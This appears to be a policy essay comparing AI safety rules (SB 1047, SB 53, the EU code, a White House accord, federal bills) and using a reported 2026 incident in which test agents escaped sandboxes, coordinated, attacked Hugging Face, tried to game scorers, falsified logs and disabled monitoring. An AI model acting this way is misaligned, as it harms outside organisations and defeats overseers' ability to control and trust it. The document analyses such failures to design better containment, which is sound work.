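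In July 2026, isolation failed in an OpenAI hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. METR, an independent evaluator, thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how that software worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

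The weak point was a service that all the agents used to download software. It wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and the agents needed only the ordinary permission to install a package. As with the four generator controls under the galley sink, each sandbox might have passed an inspection on its own. A rule requiring the company to list everything the sandboxes shared would probably have drawn attention to the service, although somebody would still have had to recognise the danger.

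METR's account is limited because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. But other companies have had broadly similar failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

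These incidents are evidence only against poor isolation. A regulator could define the assumed failure for such tests as every agent trying to get out and cooperating with the others. The company would then have to show that no agent can reach the internet or another agent, even through a shared service. An inspector could check this by trying to pass a message between two sandboxes. The cost would be moderate. For instance, the company might have to copy approved software into each sandbox beforehand.

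Separation limits a model's usefulness much more after release, because customers want agents that can read their email, change their code and use the web. A regulator could still require that an agent have only the permissions its task needs. The July incident shows that this restriction isn't always enough, since a permission that looks harmless may give the agent unexpected access.

### Models that check other models

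A developer can have a second model review what the first one does. But the two models may make the same mistakes, as models did in Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI-written programs. The shared mistakes there were programming errors, so the experiment can't show how often a monitor would miss dangerous behaviour. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

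Checkers can also see a problem and do nothing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. That would cost at least

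(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between them.

Teams of agents chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, a team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested.

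Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. The most reliable remedy was to have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

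Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the study doesn't show how well a different company's model would work as a monitor. The remedy also needs somebody who can appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agents that work for different users, points out that systems that arise on their own may have nobody who can do this.

A rule that said only "a second model must review the work" would therefore be easy to satisfy and might achieve nothing. A better rule would require that the checker can stop the work, and that the company plants known failures and reports how many the checker catches. The checker also needs trustworthy records. In about 7% of the agent records that METR examined from the July incident, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. Keeping the records where the agents can't alter them is a form of separation, so duplication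 here depends on separation.

### Filters, weights and missing knowledge

The quickest shield to install is a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Filters are also the easiest to attack. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven companies. A filter can have an excellent average and still fail. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts, and an attacker makes 1,000 different ones. If each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

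1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%

and the attacker can then share the method with others.

Filters also depend on the company's control of the model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Protecting the weights is a natural precaution to require, and it resembles ordinary computer security, which auditors already know how to examine. It can't help when developers publish the weights.

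For those models, what they learn in training matters more. Removing dangerous material from the training data reduces the hazard itself instead of guarding against it, much like fitting a weaker motor to a robot arm. Ziosi and colleagues find some evidence that such filtering can robustly keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but that it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Sorting the data is expensive and error-prone. Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but attackers can often restore the knowledge.

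Hacking would be difficult to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Finding and fixing faults in software takes most of the skills needed to exploit them, and removing those skills would make a model far less useful, including to people who defend computers. Requiring removal is more promising where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few customers would miss it, as in parts of biology. Even there, a regulator would need to test the finished model, because it may still have the ability after the relevant material is left out of its training data.

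### Debris does not adapt

All three comparisons fail for the same reason. A fragment of an engine disc hits a pipe that the designer forgot to move only by chance, but people who want to misuse a model look for whatever its developer has left unprotected, and the July incident shows that models can do so too. The FAA never has to assume that fragments cooperate, but the agents in that incident shared what they had learned, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others.

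Past tests are therefore weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. A steel plate that stopped a half-inch sphere last year will stop one this year, but people can study a filter that stopped last year's attacks and invent new ones that it may not stop.

Aviation already has a precaution against an intelligent enemy. The FAA requires a gap between vital aircraft systems partly because of bombs, and a bomber who knows about the gap can't make the same explosion reach any further. Some AI precautions also work even when an attacker knows about them. For example, even a clever attacker can't use a network connection that doesn't exist.

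This reply is good for precautions that take away access or ability, but weak for filters and monitors. It is also incomplete for two reasons. First, a bomber rarely gets a second attempt, whereas somebody attacking a model can easily make thousands. Second, engineers understand how a blast spreads through a fuselage, whereas OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents were isolated.

A regulator should give the most credit to precautions that still work when the attacker knows all about them. Filters and monitors are worth requiring as a second layer, provided that skilled people keep trying to defeat them and the company has to respond to what they find. The failure that companies are required to plan for would also need frequent revision. The FAA still uses fragment sizes from 1997, but a description of what an AI agent might attempt could be out of date within months.

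### What the EU code and the White House accord require

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes commitments for developers of models that the AI Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". This category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can sign the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so it works much like a means of compliance in aviation.

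President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

The main duties compare as follows.

| Duty | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office | EU code | Process |
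| Model and estimate severe risks | EU code | Process |
| Apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | EU code | Target, but not necessarily a number |
| Add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, or else halt or withdraw the model | EU code | Precaution, triggered by the target |
| Give reasons for releasing the model | EU code | Process |
| Report serious incidents | EU code | Process |
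| Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use | Accord | Process |
| Ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Accord | Required result, with no number and no stated precaution |
| Have an internal team check the controls and fix problems | Accord | Process |
| Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Accord | Process |
| Have an independent board committee oversee all this | Accord | Process |

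The EU code is closer to a very flexible risk target than to a precautionary rule. A developer may express a risk as a range of probabilities or as a word such as "moderate". The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining that term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

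The Act has a similar gap. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note that the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but that the EU has issued no method for calculating it. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies exploit this freedom to make their systems look less dangerous. The code's safety margin helps counter this because it obliges a company to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers get around, though it would help more if the code fixed the margin's size.

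Most of the accord is about process. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the president describing the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Companies could therefore have different auditors check different controls against different standards.

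The accord's clause on hacking is the exception. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Like the FAA's single-failure rule, this clause requires a result without prescribing how to achieve it. But unlike the FAA's rule, the accord doesn't specify which failure designers must assume, so a company could conclude that its models are well behaved and leave a shared service running between its sandboxes.

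The companies could still fill this gap. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require that tests of hacking ability share no service that agents can use to communicate, that agents can't alter the records of their actions, and that someone with the power to stop a test is watching it. An auditor could check each requirement without estimating any probabilities.

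## Enforcing AI safety rules before harm

The White House accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds that two test environments share a service can report the fault but can't make the company fix it. Requiring a fix takes the power to enforce rules before harm occurs, which aviation and workplace regulators have long had. In 2024 California's legislature tried to create similar powers for AI through a bill, and most later American laws and proposals respond to the argument over it.

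### The dispute over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

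The bill therefore mixed several types of rule. The requirement to be able to shut a model down is a precaution, and an inspector could check it by asking for a demonstration. The protocol and audits are process requirements. The ban on unreasonable risk works like a risk target without a number.

In the version before the Assembly in July 2024, a developer's testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. If the protocol was inadequate, the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider.

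Anthropic (2024) objected in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. It accepted that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but wanted to replace what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Its plan had three parts:

- Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what was in it.
- Before any harm, the state could act mainly against developers that failed to publish or follow their protocol, or that lied about it.
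- If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

The letter also allowed the state to act against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", so Anthropic did not oppose all enforcement before harm.

Wiener amended the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for an advocacy group that supported the bill, lists the changes. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases, and eliminated the Frontier Model Division. The state could still ask a court for an order before anyone was hurt, but under California law it would have to show that a wrongful act threatened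 irreparable injury.

If a developer had skipped its promised safety tests and, by luck, nothing had gone wrong, the state could have sought a penalty under the July text. Under the August text, it would first have had to show that the omission created an imminent risk, or persuade a judge that irreparable injury was threatened. The amended bill kept something like a British prohibition notice, which depends on danger, but lost most of the function of an improvement notice, which requires a breach to be corrected even when danger isn't close.

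The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted. But he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people would use them.

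### Too late or too early

Part of the case against relying on liability is Shavell's point about firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, since the worst outcomes people fear from AI would cost more than any company is worth. Even when a company could pay, liability deters it only as much as it believes an accident is likely. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected liability is $10 million, which would justify substantial spending on safety. A company that believes the chance is 1 in a million will calculate an expected liability of $10,000 and spend almost nothing.

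Anthropic presented this as an advantage because it thought deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". But a sceptic who was wrong would also endanger everyone else, who would have no say in the decision to ignore the risk.

The opposing argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions to require. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, with its chief executive involved, but still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. The company warned that the state might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

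The Assembly committee quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

Anthropic's argument was strong in 2024 for tests of a model's behaviour, which researchers were still inventing. But security engineers had spent decades isolating computers, protecting files from theft and keeping records that an intruder can't alter, so the argument was weak for those precautions. SB 1047 put all of these measures under one general duty, which gave Anthropic reason to complain that the standards were vague as well as burdensome. A shorter bill that required a few established precautions would have been harder to attack on this ground.

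### Holding developers to their own frameworks

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. It became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't prescribe what they must promise in it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

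The bill lost several provisions in the legislature, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from September 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but by July this bill already required them only to disclose whether they had that ability.

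The first public accusation under the law, against OpenAI, shows what this approach can catch. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to place it in one of three tiers for each risk, with precautions attached to each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, a preview of it and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

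Whoever is right, the Midas Project only had to compare the promises OpenAI published with the reports OpenAI published. It did not have to wait for someone to be hurt or estimate the probability of harm. This is an advantage over a general duty of care, whose meaning a court might have to settle first.

But OpenAI is accused of omitting an assessment, not a safeguard. It could have avoided the accusation by promising less, and a company whose framework commits it only to "consider" a safeguard can hardly breach that framework. The law therefore gives companies' lawyers a reason to remove the specific commitments that make a framework useful.

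The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If a promised precaution costs $3 million and the company expects a single fine, breaking the promise is cheaper even if the attorney general is certain to notice.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature's original version barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this ban with duties close to California's. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one federal bill, as introduced, would have made the subject of all three state laws a federal matter.

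The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more direct control. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that signs the code of practice still writes its own framework, but the Commission can challenge that framework without waiting for the developer to break a promise.

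| Law or bill | What it requires | Who may act before harm | Is harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Attorney general, by suing for up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (applies from January 2027) | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Attorney general, by suing for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | No |
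| AI Act, EU (in force) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission, by ordering changes, restricting the model or fining up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US (revised bill) | Review by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, by blocking dangerous models | No |
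| MONITOR Act, US (bill) | Approval before releasing an advanced model | The same department, by refusing approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act, US (discussion draft) | Meet safety standards set by the government, with its evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary, by blocking release | No, but developers would also be liable for some harm afterwards |

### The federal bills

The federal bills began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, the draft called for safety testing, independent audits and transparency reports, and would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. A centre in the Commerce Department would have written voluntary standards. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft, and its safety provisions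 went into the FRONTIER Act in July.

As introduced, that bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised it to preserve stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

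In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills as they stood on 4 December 2026 and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

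MONITOR comes closest to an aircraft's type certificate, because the developer has to obtain approval before release. The FAA can refuse a certificate because an applicant hasn't dealt with failures it knows about in advance, such as a jammed rudder or a burst disc. An AI regulator without a comparable list would have to judge each model by a general impression of its safety. The SAFE draft could supply the list if the officials who write its standards include specific precautions. A release licence does nothing about a model that escapes during testing, whereas SAFE's evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally.

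Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would make outside evaluators review each large developer regularly. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it could foresee the model soon causing damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The compulsory outside review is a bigger change from Anthropic's earlier position than the power to halt a model, since the 2024 letter had already made an exception for imminent catastrophes.

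Requiring officials to show that harm is imminent before they act suits a factory where a wall is about to fall, but it suits AI badly. Officials would have to show that a catastrophe is both likely and close, and precautions are usually required because good evidence on that point is lacking. In Britain, Parliament dropped the imminence condition for immediate prohibition notices. An emergency power limited to imminent harm is worth having, but only alongside a power to correct ordinary breaches.

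The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, and ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

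SB 53 has a similar gap. The July 2025 draft counted a loss of control as a reportable incident if it damaged property, but the September text requires death or bodily injury. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody would be reportable mainly if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators learned a great deal from DC-10s that landed safely after losing two of their three hydraulic systems. A reporting rule that leaves out such near misses loses evidence that regulators could get without anyone being hurt. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

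### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after leaving out or removing the safeguards it puts on public versions. It claims that agents had already escaped and misused other organisations' resources in the weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

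Bonta relies on two old and general kinds of law. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court that accepted this argument would be weighing risk against sacrifice, much as the English court did in the case of the unsupported mine road.

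OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The two sides also disagree about who should take the precautions. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's leaders compare AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws. Governments and drivers are mostly responsible for those measures. The state argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments. For tests inside a company's own buildings, the state's position is much stronger than OpenAI's, because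 people outside can't protect themselves against an attack they don't know is coming.

Bonta's suit against OpenAI is a useful test of liability after an incident, though the incident was far smaller than the catastrophes Anthropic's 2024 plan was meant to address. Under that plan, the state could have enforced little except honesty, which is also the subject of about half of Bonta's case. If he wins only on the claim that OpenAI misled people, other companies will learn to promise less. They will have a reason to improve containment if he wins on public nuisance, because a court will then have held that poor containment can be unlawful in itself.

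The court order the state is seeking may matter more than the money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is asking the judge to make OpenAI change how it works, which could prevent a worse attack. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

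Two weaknesses of acting after harm are already visible. First, a judge who knows that the attack happened will easily believe Bonta's claim that it was "entirely foreseeable". The earlier escapes would be better evidence, if the state can prove that OpenAI had signs of them at the time. Second, the state has to find out afterwards what happened. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and four months after the attack it was still trying to learn how many other attacks there had been. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) asserts a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release, but no inspector had checked the test environment before the attack.

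### One duty written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from breaking out of hacking tests. It could write the duty as a risk target:

> The chance that a test of hacking ability leads to unauthorised access to an outside computer must not exceed 1 in 10,000.

An inspector could check the developer's calculation for mistakes but could not confirm the answer. By the 3/n bound, the developer would need 30,000 tests without an escape, all under similar conditions, to show that it met the target, and it might replace the model before finishing them. The target is easier to enforce after escapes have occurred. A company with 80 escapes would need to have run at least 800,000 tests for its average to be within the limit, and an inspector could ask to see the count.

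As a precaution, the duty might read:

> Before testing a model's hacking ability, the developer must assume that every agent will try to escape and will share what it learns with the others. No agent may have a route to an outside network or to another test, including through a shared service. Agents must not be able to alter the records of their actions or switch off the monitoring. A named person must be able to stop the whole test within one minute. The developer must also take every other reasonably practicable precaution and, if challenged over one it omitted, must prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable.

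An inspector can check most of this in an afternoon. The inspector could run a harmless program in one test environment to see whether it can send a message to another environment, try to delete a log entry, and order a stop without warning and time it. The monitoring clause addresses a known problem. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

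This version has faults too. An inspector's program will be less resourceful than a frontier model, so the model might find a way out even if the program doesn't. Some tests may need a realistic copy of the internet, which would be expensive for the developer to build. The one-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary, like the NRC's 20 feet. The last sentence is meant to cover weaknesses that the drafters didn't foresee. It is the hardest part to enforce, although placing the burden of proof on the developer helps.

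As a process, the duty might be:

> The developer must write, publish and follow a plan for containing models during tests of hacking ability. An outside evaluator must review the plan every year, and the developer must report any escape within 15 days.

Under this duty, an inspector could check that the plan exists, the review took place and the company did what it had promised. If the company had promised separate networks, their absence would be a breach, but if it had promised only "appropriate isolation", the inspector would again have to argue about what is appropriate. This duty is the easiest to enact and the least likely to become outdated, and the reports would show which precautions were failing.

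The best statute would use the second draft for precautions that engineers already understand and the third for finding new ones. The one-minute limit and other details belong in guidance that the regulator revises at least once a year, and developers should be free to show that another method works equally well. The target is more useful to the regulator than to the inspector, as a rough way to decide which kinds of test need the strictest isolation. Under any of these wordings, someone would need access to the test environment to check compliance, and the evaluators in the SAFE draft would be well placed to do that.
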